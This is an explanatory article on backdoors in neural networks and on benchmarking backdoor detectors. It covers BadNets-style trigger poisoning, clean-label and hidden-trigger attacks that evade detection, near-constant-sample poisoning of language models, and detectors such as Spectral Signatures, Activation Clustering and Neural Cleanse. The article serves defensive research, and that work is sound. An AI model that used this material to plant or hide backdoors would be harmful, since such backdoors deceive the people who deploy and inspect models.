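# Benchmarks for neural network backdoors, and why detectors need training data

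## What is a backdoored neural network, and what is a detector asked to decide?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as its user expects. The trigger may be a small pattern in an image, or a word, phrase or topic in a text. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the network to do when the trigger is present, such as giving a chosen label or writing insecure code. Many researchers use the word "trojan" instead of "backdoor", and Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) use both words for the same attack in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*. A backdoor detector is a program that looks for signs of such tampering. A benchmark for detectors is a shared collection of networks, some clean and some backdoored,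 on which researchers can compare detectors.

Model files can also carry the older kind of trojan, a malicious program that poses as a harmless one, but this is a different problem from a neural backdoor. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found five malicious ones. The largest campaign had appended a Windows remote-access program to the model file. A scanner can search for such code, but a neural backdoor contains none. It is stored in the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the weights that encode it are the same kind of numbers as the others.

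Neural backdoors are still found mostly in the laboratory. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, that hidden triggers had not yet been found in the wild, but that this did not guarantee safety.

### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the first backdoor attack on an image classifier. Here it is with round numbers. A company trains a traffic-sign classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs. An attacker has got at 500 of them, all stop signs, pasted a small yellow square on each sign and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". The poisoning rate is the number of altered examples divided by the size of the training set:

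$$\varepsilon = \frac{M}{N} = \frac{500}{50{,}000} = 1\%$$

Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The 500 altered photographs look like ordinary stop signs except for the square, while the untouched stop signs in the set still have the right label. The network can fit both groups only if its answer depends on the square. Gu and colleagues saw traces of this in their own sign classifier, where three groups of neurons in a late layer fired only when the sticker was in the picture.

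Now the company tests its classifier on 10,000 photographs that it kept out of training. None shows a yellow square, so the test never activates the backdoor, and the classifier scores about as well as one without a backdoor. Even if five of the photographs happened to show a stop sign with a yellow square, the five extra errors would lower the accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. At an accuracy of 96%, chance differences in which photographs are tested already move the score by about 0.2 points. To expose the backdoor, the company would need many test photographs with the trigger on them, and only the attacker knows what the trigger is.

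Gu and colleagues got the same kind of result in a real experiment, using 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three broad classes. An honestly trained network averaged 90.0% on clean images. The network with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3%, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. A network with a picture of a flower as its trigger averaged 90.2% on clean images, slightly better than the honestly trained one, and misclassified 93.7% of stop signs with the flower. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

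### Measuring the attack

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it shows the target behaviour. For a classifier $f$, ordinary test examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a function $\varphi$ that adds the trigger $t$ to an input, and a target label $y^*$:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big] \qquad\quad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[f(\varphi(x_j,t))=y^*\big]$$

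The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a tester adds the yellow square to 1,000 new photographs of stop signs and the network classifies 970 of them as speed limit signs, the attack success rate is 97%. An attacker wants both clean accuracy and attack success rate to be high, and a small poisoning rate is often enough. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) altered 600 of 50,000 images of handwritten digits, or 1.2%. Their network had an attack success rate of 99.86% and a clean accuracy of 98.86%, compared with 98.62% for a network without a backdoor.

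The formula for attack success rate leaves open which images to include. The tester should leave out images that already belong to the target class, since a network without a backdoor would also assign them to that class. The result also depends on which other classes are tested. Gao and colleagues built one network whose trigger was meant to work on only seven of ten classes of object. It succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from those seven, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Averaging over all the classes would understate how well the attack works on the classes it was built for.

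A trigger can also lower accuracy just by obscuring part of the input. When Gu and colleagues put yellow squares on signs, the accuracy of the clean network, which had no backdoor, fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. For this reason, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also measures both numbers on a matching clean model and attributes only the difference to the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a collection of attacks and defences for image classifiers, adds a third number, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that still get their original, correct label. Robust accuracy and attack success need not add up to 100%, because a network can give a triggered input a label that is neither the target nor the correct one.

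For language models, the poisoning rate can be misleading. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and found that an attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents across this range. As a share of the training set, that number is about forty times smaller in the largest set than in the smallest, so an attack may succeed even at a rate that seems negligible.

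### Four jobs that go by the name of detection

Papers on "backdoor detection" may be about any of four jobs. They fall to different people, who hold different things and need different answers.

In poisoned-sample detection, the owner of a dataset wants to know which examples to throw out before training on it. In the traffic-sign case, the right answer is a list of the 500 poisoned photographs. One method, Activation Clustering, groups the training examples by the internal activity they produce in a network, on the expectation that the poisoned ones will form their own cluster. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), these methods work better when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data.

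Model-level detection helps the buyer of a finished network decide whether it contains a backdoor. The detector gives the whole model a single score, so the buyer can reject a backdoored model without learning what the trigger was.

An auditor who must justify a verdict or help repair the model also needs to know the trigger, here the yellow square, and the label it produces. The usual approach is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for an input change that causes a suspected target behaviour. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes how this works in Neural Cleanse, an early and much-copied method. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that pushes images into that class, and it flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small change. For example, getting photographs classified as "warning" signs might require repainting half the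 picture, while "speed limit" requires only a few yellow pixels. Neural Cleanse thus reaches the buyer's verdict by searching for the trigger the auditor needs, which is one reason the two jobs get confused. However, the search may find a different small pattern that works as well as the yellow square, in which case the verdict is right but the recovered trigger is wrong.

The operator of a system already in use has a narrower problem: does the image that has just come in contain a trigger? *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, recommends such run-time filters above all where nobody can retrain or inspect the model. STRIP, the method of Gao and colleagues, blends the incoming image with $N$ other images, one at a time, and records how much the network's answers vary. The measure is the average entropy,

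$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\,\log_2 p_{n,i}\Big),$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. An ordinary stop sign blended with other pictures produces unsure and shifting answers, hence a high $H$. If the yellow square is in the image, the network goes on answering "speed limit" whatever lies underneath, and $H$ falls towards zero. The filter rejects any image whose $H$ is below a set threshold. The method depends on a trigger that overrides everything else in the picture, and Gao and colleagues concede that a trigger which works only on certain classes may get past it. A quiet filter is also no evidence that the model is clean, since the attacker may not have used the trigger yet.

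### Scoring a detector

Suppose a model-level detector gives each of nine models a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more suspicious. Four models have backdoors and score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Five are clean and score 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every model that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags.

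| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.28 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

A lower threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it, AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance in one number. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly picked backdoored model scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

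AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. TrojAI's organisers first used cross-entropy, which treats each score as a probability and gives a large loss to confident mistakes. For a clean model, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3, a score of 0.999 gives 6.9, and a score of exactly 1 gives an infinite loss. Reese and colleagues report that the competing teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities and learned to clip extreme scores, and that the programme eventually made AUROC its main measure.

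AUROC does not account for how rare backdoors are. Suppose a buyer applies the middle row of the table to 1,000 downloaded models, one of which has a backdoor. The detector will probably catch that one, but it will also flag about 200 clean models. The buyer needs to know the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, which can be poor even when the AUROC is respectable.

The same percentages also mean different things for different tasks. A run-time filter accepts or rejects individual inputs, so Gao and colleagues report a false rejection rate (the share of clean inputs refused) and a false acceptance rate (the share of triggered inputs let through). At a 1% false rejection rate, the false acceptance rate in their tests was 0% on small colour photographs and 1.85% for a nine-pixel square on handwritten digits. Poisoned-sample detection examines training examples instead. A method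 that finds 99% of the 500 altered stop signs misses five, and if it also flags 1% of the clean photographs, it discards 495 good ones.

For model-level detection, even the right answer can be hard to determine. "Backdoored" describes how somebody made the model, but the detector can examine only the finished model. Reese and colleagues point out that a network that always misreads one kind of sign may be a trojan or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to fool a network, also work on networks that nobody tampered with, and an adversarial patch can look much like a trigger. False positives of this kind were a problem throughout TrojAI, and its organisers tried to limit them by building test models that were accurate and hard to fool with adversarial examples.

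### Who planted it, and what the user is left holding

One kind of attacker only poisons data. He might post doctored photographs online and wait for the company to collect them. The company still does its own training, so it has all 50,000 photographs, including the 500 doctored ones, which are evidence of the attack but may be hard to spot.

Another kind of attacker supplies the finished model. Gu and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, outsourced training, the company sends its photographs and a network design to a contractor, who sends back the weights. The company has its original photographs but not the altered copy that the contractor trained on. In the second, the user downloads a model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task. Adapting the model does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their US sign network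 on clean Swedish signs, the new network's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

Someone who downloads a model from an attacker will almost never get the data that would reveal the attack, and Gao and colleagues assume that no attacker supplies the poisoned examples with the model. The attacker could publish a clean dataset and claim that the model was trained on it, which the user could not easily check. A poisoned training set may not even exist, because an attacker who controls the model can change the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe one such method for language models, BadEdit, which needs only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts.

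Honest suppliers often withhold their training data too. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A missing dataset is therefore no reason to suspect a model, and a detector that needs the training data can't be used on most of the models people now download.

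Researchers describe a defender's access as white-box or black-box, but they define the terms differently. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) define a white-box defender as one who has the architecture, the weights, the training procedure and the training data. A black-box defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs, as a customer of an online service does. Everything in between is grey-box, including a defender who has downloaded the weights but not the data. Other authors call any defender who can read the weights "white-box", so a method with that label may or may not need the training set. A black-box method may also need data. Abad and colleagues assume in all three cases that the defender has some trusted clean examples that were not used in training, and they call this standard in the literature. STRIP, which doesn't use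 the network's internals, takes the images it blends from such a set.

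## Why can published attack and detector results not be compared?

A published score for an attack or a detector depends on the dataset, the network architecture, the trigger, the poisoning rate, the metric, the settings of each method and the information the detector is allowed to use. Two papers seldom have all of these in common, so a detector that scores 95% in one paper may be worse than a detector that scores 80% in another.

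Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, tested a detector of the same name on more than 10,000 image classifiers. On average, it caught more backdoored models than seven earlier detectors, with lower false positive rates. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, then ran BARBIE on their own collection of models. It caught 88% of 1,350 backdoored models but flagged 59% of 232 clean ones, by far the highest false positive rate of the eight detectors they compared. They suspect the cause was the variety among their clean models, which they had trained from scratch with different random seeds. They were also promoting a rival detector, HTell, which ranked first in their comparison. Without a shared set of models, a reader can't tell whether BARBIE is fragile or the second test was unusually hard on it.

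### Attacks under common conditions

Attack results have the same problem. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the original experiment for each of four published attacks on image classifiers, then changed one condition at a time. They ran most experiments 100 times.

Two of the four are backdoor attacks, and both are "clean-label", meaning that the attacker alters images slightly but keeps their correct labels, so a person checking the data should notice nothing. The clean-label backdoor attack distorts each image to make its ordinary features less useful to the network, then adds a small patch that becomes the trigger. In the hidden trigger backdoor attack, the poisoned images show no patch. The attacker optimises them so that the network represents them internally much like images with the patch. The other two attacks, Feature Collision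 and Convex Polytope, use no trigger and try to get one particular image misclassified.

| Condition | Clean-label backdoor: attack success | Hidden trigger backdoor: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 86% | 69% |
| Victim network changed to ResNet-18, a widely used design | 80% | 18% |
| Each pixel may change by 8 steps out of 255, instead of 16 | 10% | 59% |
| Training with normalised images, random flips and random crops | 1% | 11% |

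The clean-label attack looks stronger in the first row and much weaker in the third, where the alterations must be harder to see. Flips and crops, which are routine in image training, nearly eliminate both attacks. One likely reason is that they move or cut off a patch that the attacker always puts in the same corner.

Trigger size also affects the results. The original papers used a 3×3-pixel patch for the clean-label attack and an 8×8 patch for the hidden trigger attack. With a 3×3 patch, the hidden trigger attack succeeded in only 20% of trials. The image on the patch matters too. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the clean-label attack the hidden trigger attack's patch, shrunk to 3×3, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

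Papers usually state an attacker's budget as a poisoning rate, but at a fixed rate, one attack can become more successful and another less successful as the dataset grows. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% while they enlarged the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500. The success rate of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%, while that of Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26%. Researchers using the same poisoning rate could therefore rank these two attacks in opposite orders if their datasets differ in size.

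Some of the original results also came from very few trials. The paper that introduced the hidden trigger attack used ten trials on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For an attack that succeeds about 69% of the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 15 percentage points with ten trials and 5 points with 100.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a standard test for six attacks. It used the same randomly drawn images for each attack, 5×5 patches and ordinary training practice, and it limited changes to 8 steps per pixel. When they trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 1% of trials and the hidden trigger backdoor in 3%. These figures apply only to attacks that keep the correct labels and barely change the images. The test leaves out BadNets, the method in the stop-sign example,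 which changes the labels and visibly alters the images.

Even under common conditions, the ranking of attacks changed with the dataset. When the attacker knew the victim's network and the victim retrained only its last layer, Convex Polytope beat Feature Collision by 33% to 22% on CIFAR-10 but lost by 14% to 49% on TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger images. Schwarzschild and colleagues also keep a public leaderboard, and entrants must post their poisoned images online so that others can check the results. One entry gives Feature Collision 32% where the paper gives 2%, a discrepancy that an outsider could settle using the posted images.

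### What 183 papers on defences tested

Abad and colleagues did a similar but larger audit of defences, recording how each of their 183 papers tested its defence. The papers were published from 2018 to 2025, almost entirely at nine leading security and AI conferences. About 80% came with source code, so the main obstacle to comparison is the experiments themselves. Most papers used three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks. The two most common attacks, BadNets and Blended (which lays a faint image over the whole picture), date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021.

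More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Abad and colleagues give this figure in their introduction, but in their conclusion they write that 73% were tested *only* on these datasets. The first version is more plausible, because they also found that most papers used three datasets. ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, appears in about 20% of papers.

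About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. These figures contradict the introduction's claim that such tests almost never happen. Only about 5% of papers reported running time, and only nine of the 183 measured how well the attack was hidden.

Most papers also did not discuss what their defence does to a clean model, although this has improved over the years. This is a serious gap for someone who screens downloaded models, because nearly all of them will be clean.

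### Running sixteen defences again

Abad and colleagues then tested a selection of defences. They usually give the number as fifteen, but their table of methods lists sixteen. Thirteen went through the main experiment, which covered three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), four architectures, five attacks and four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%, plus runs without poisoning. The other three, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, are model-level detectors and were tested separately. The thirteen work in other ways, such as cleaning the training data, training more cautiously, repairing a finished network or filtering inputs. The main experiment is therefore good evidence about how the field tests its methods, but only indirect evidence about detectors for finished models.

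Many of the thirteen defences failed on ImageNet-1K. Without a defence, the poisoned networks classified roughly 64% to 82% of clean images correctly. With NAD or Reback, clean accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. ABL did no better on poisoned data, and with I-BAU accuracy was 1% to 2%. Three more defences did not finish within ten hours. BadExpert preserved accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 57% to 69% of the time. Only Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, both kept the network accurate and removed the backdoor.

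Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they think this probably made several defences look worse than they are. A user who saw an accuracy of 0.1% would change the settings. The collapses show that published settings do not carry over to a larger dataset, but the experiments did not test how well the same methods would do after careful tuning. They also covered only images, and sixteen defences and five attacks are a small sample of what exists.

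A collapsed network can also produce a meaningless attack success rate. On ImageNet-1K with no poisoning, and therefore no backdoor, Reback's average attack success rate was 62.5%. This is probably because a collapsed network gives nearly every image the same label. If that label is the attacker's target, nearly every triggered image counts as a successful attack.

The opposite error is to credit a defence with stopping an attack that never worked. AdvDoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern computed to mislead the network, succeeded on 99% of triggered images with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With the same architecture on ImageNet-1K and no defence, it succeeded on 0.02%, so any defence tested in that setting would seem perfect. Abad and colleagues found that many papers omit the attack's success rate without a defence.

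Results also vary by chance from run to run. In ten repetitions of one experiment for each defence (BadNets on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%), clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. If a paper reports only a single run, its method's ranking may be due to luck.

Abad and colleagues tested the three model-level detectors on ten poisoned models per setting and counted how many each detector found. The detectors generally caught working BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors. They missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack, and did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on other architectures. Ten models give only a rough estimate. If a detector finds seven of ten, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Because all ten models had backdoors, the test could not measure false positives.

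### How one choice reverses a ranking

In experiments by Abad and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, several pairs of methods swap ranks when a single condition changes. Abad and colleagues report averages over several attacks and architectures.

| What changes | Methods and measure | One choice | Another choice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Clean accuracy after Metasift and after NAD, 0.5% poisoned | CIFAR-100: 13% and 65% | ImageNet-1K: 71% and 0.1% | Abad and colleagues |
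| Poisoning rate | Attack success after Metasift and after Trap and Replace, CIFAR-100 | 0.5% poisoned: 8% and 27% | 20% poisoned: 68% and 18% | Abad and colleagues |
| Metric | AIBD and PDB, CIFAR-100, 1% poisoned | Attack success: 0.1% and 37% | Clean accuracy: 3% and 65% | Abad and colleagues |
| Architecture | Backdoored models caught by BARBIE and by DQ | ResNet-18: 44 and 37 of 48 | ResNet-50: 13 and 36 of 48 | Yu and colleagues |

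Part of the change in the poisoning-rate row may come from a different mix of attacks. Narcissus poisons only one class, and each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at higher poisoning rates leave it out.

The metric row shows why attack success alone is not enough. AIBD almost eliminates the attack but also ruins the classifier, so a reader who saw only attack success would pick it. Among the surveyed papers, about 65% at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported attack success, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy.

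The results in the architecture row may be due to a setting. BARBIE searches by optimisation, and Yu and colleagues gave it the same number of steps on every network, although a larger network may need more. DQ only examines average weights in the last layer, so it has no such setting. But its performance also varied with architecture in another test on CIFAR-10, where it caught all 32 backdoored GoogLeNet models and none of the 32 backdoored PreAct ResNet-18 models. *ArcGen* (2025) similarly reports that black-box detectors perform worse on architectures that were absent from their training. Since most defence papers use some version of ResNet, a high score may partly reflect a good fit to that family.

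Triggers of the same kind can also give very different results. MM-BD, a detector meant to work for any trigger pattern, caught 16 of 20 CIFAR-10 models backdoored with one coloured patch but only 4 of 20 with another. How the model was trained matters too. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) studied more than 30,000 models and found that detectors that need no data failed on most pre-trained models, despite strong published results.

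Differences in defender access are harder to see in a table of scores. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse and a detector called FeatureRE used real images, while the other detectors had none. A user without data could not run those two, however well they scored. *DeBackdoor*, a paper on a detector presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, argues that most existing methods make assumptions that do not hold for a developer who gets a model from a third party.

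Tuning a detector can amount to giving it extra access. Abad and colleagues tuned nothing, whereas Yu and colleagues adjusted each earlier detector's threshold for every pair of dataset and architecture, using hundreds of models they knew to be clean or backdoored. They calibrated HTell in a similar way, on 85 clean and 485 backdoored models. HTell needs no images, but its 99% true positive rate and 2% false positive rate apply to a user who has such a labelled collection of models or gets suitable thresholds from someone else.

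Even two numbers in the same column may measure different things. In Yu and colleagues' main comparison, BARBIE only has to flag a backdoored model, while the other methods must also find the target class, so BARBIE's 88% is easier to achieve than Neural Cleanse's 47%. BARBIE is scored on the buyer's task, and Neural Cleanse on something closer to the auditor's. Other papers, including *ArcGen*, report AUROC, which can't be converted into a true positive rate at a particular threshold without the individual scores.

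### The cost of a fair comparison

The obvious remedy is to test every method under every condition, but the number of runs grows quickly. In the study by Abad and colleagues, five attacks, four poisoning rates, four architectures and three datasets give

$$5 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 = 240$$

possible backdoored models, and running fifteen defences on each gives 240 × 15 = 3,600 runs. The researchers report 2,798 successful runs, which took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. At that average, all 3,600 would take about 219 days. Repeating each one ten times, as the researchers did for their single test of random variation, would take six years on one processor.

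The 170 days exclude runs that timed out and all runs of Neural Cleanse and Unicorn. Including preparation and failed attempts, the study used a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

Detectors can also be slow to run. In Yu and colleagues' tests on TinyImageNet, Neural Cleanse took more than 24 hours per model, while DQ took less than a millisecond. At 24 hours each, running Neural Cleanse on the 324 TinyImageNet models in their comparison would take one machine most of a year. To save time, Yu and colleagues had Neural Cleanse examine only the suspected target class on the two datasets with the most classes, which is another way their tests differed from how a real user would have to run it.

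Most of the difficulty is that each test example for a model-level detector is a trained network, whereas for an image classifier it is a photograph. Training 10,000 networks at one hour each takes over 400 days of computing. But a small test set cannot establish a low false positive rate. If a detector flags none of 100 clean models, its true false positive rate could still be about 3%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 clean models, again with none flagged.

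A small group can still build a large collection of models if the images are small. Yu and colleagues trained nearly 7,000 models on a server with two graphics cards, but their largest dataset was TinyImageNet. Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the number of networks in their benchmark, and cut one test from 100 trials to 25, so that researchers with modest equipment could use it. Limited computing power also helps explain why so many papers rely on CIFAR-10, ResNet and BadNets.

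Sharing trained networks would save the most work in model-level detection, because these detectors take finished networks and the same collection can be used for every detector. A defence that acts during training needs a new training run every time. Public projects such as TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench save researchers some of this work by sharing code and, in some cases, trained models.

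## Why do many detectors need the training data or clean samples?

A shared collection of trained models can test a detector only if it includes all the inputs the detector needs. Some detectors take the whole training set, including the poisoned examples, and use the network only to sort the examples. Others examine a trained model but need clean samples, because they look for a backdoor by altering ordinary inputs and recording how the model's outputs change.

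### Finding the poisoned examples in a training set

Spectral Signatures is a method for poisoned-sample detection that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed for users who train a network on data from an outside source. It works on features, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes from an input shortly before the final decision. A network that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, so poisoned images can lie far from clean ones in the features even when they look alike as pictures. The method has six steps:

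1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned examples.
2. Take the $n$ examples that carry one particular label and compute the feature vector $R(x_i)$ of each.
3. Centre the vectors by subtracting their mean, $\bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x_i)$.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred vectors as its rows.
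5. Give each example the outlier score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar{R})\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the user thinks possible. After doing this for every label, retrain the network from scratch.

Suppose that the "speed limit" class in the traffic-sign example holds 4,500 real speed-limit signs and the 500 doctored stop signs, so a share $\varepsilon$ = 10% of the class is poisoned. Suppose also that the features of each group have a variance of 1 in every direction, and that the centres of the two groups are 10 units apart. Along the line that joins the centres, the variance of the whole class is

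$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\times 10^2 = 1 + 0.1\times 0.9\times 100 = 10,$$

compared with 1 in any direction at right angles to it, so $v$ points along that line. The class mean lies 1 unit from the centre of the real signs and 9 units from the centre of the doctored ones. A typical real sign therefore scores 1 and a typical doctored one 81. The method removes the 750 images with the highest scores, which are the 500 doctored signs and 250 real ones.

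Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the centres of the groups and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. In the example, the squared distance is 100 and the condition asks for 60. If only 1% of the class were poisoned, it would ask for 600. The guarantee is thus harder to meet when poisoned examples are rare, although the method may still work where the guarantee does not apply.

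Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class of CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class. When they put poisoned cars in the cat class, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of their sixteen main experiments and missed 57 of 250 in the worst case. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method failed on raw pixels, where the signal from the trigger was too weak.

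The method also removes many clean images. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at most 250 are poisoned. It removes just as many when the data isn't poisoned, so the removal is not evidence of an attack.

 

The method can also fail when the features of the two groups overlap, which the hidden trigger attack is designed to cause. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which introduced the attack, tested Spectral Signatures with 100 poisoned images among 800 and restricted the search to the right class. Spectral Signatures still found none of the poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested.

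*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced Activation Clustering, which starts the same way. The user trains a network on the suspect data, runs every training example through it, and collects the activity of the last hidden layer, one class at a time. The method compresses each example's activity to ten numbers and applies k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres, here two. A real speed-limit sign and a doctored stop sign get the same label for different reasons, so they should land in different clusters.

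K-means returns two clusters for a clean class as well, so the user still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of deciding on ten classes of digits, traffic signs and film reviews:

- **Relative size.** When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the clusters held 85% and 15% of the images. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70% to 30%.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the class of warning signs scored 0.09 with and without poison.
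- **Reclassification.** The user trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then has it classify that cluster. Clean images mostly get their own label back, while poisoned ones almost never do: the share was at most 5% in any class. This worked for all ten classes, at the cost of a second training run.

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. A person can also inspect the clusters. In the test on film reviews, the attacker added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the most typical words in the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the trigger word.

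These tests poisoned a large share of a class, from 10% to 33%. On traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less, so they have no results for lower rates there. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that subtle triggers, such as a single pixel, can leave poisoned and clean features poorly separated.

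Neither method can run on a downloaded model alone, because both work by finding the poisoned examples. If a user runs Spectral Signatures on the backdoored sign classifier with 1,000 clean photographs of speed-limit signs, the direction of greatest variation will reflect something ordinary, such as lighting, and the highest scores will go to unusual but harmless photographs. K-means might split the same set into bright and dark pictures. The backdoor is in the weights, but none of these photographs activates it. Newer versions have the same limit. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies Spectral Signatures to models of program code, and the procedure still begins by training a model on the supplied training set.

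In return, neither method needs data that the user already trusts. Chen and colleagues present this as their main advance, because some earlier defences required 10,000 to 60,000 verified images for the digit task alone.

### Neural Cleanse: searching for a trigger with clean samples

Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, uses clean images to search for small changes that make the model assign images to a given label, and flags the label if the change needed is abnormally small. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues assume that the user has the finished model and a set of correctly labelled samples for testing it, but not the poisoned training set.

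The search adjusts two things at once. The pattern $\Delta$ is a picture of the same size as the input, and the mask $m$ determines how much of the pattern shows at each pixel. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour channel $c$, the altered image is

$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. For a candidate target label $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the method then solves

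$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,\,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|.$$

The first term is small when the network $f$ gives the altered images the label $y_t$. The second penalizes the size of the mask, $|m|$, which is the sum of its values and roughly the number of pixels replaced. Without the penalty, the search could paste a whole speed-limit sign over every image. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs, so that the final change works on more than 99% of the images.

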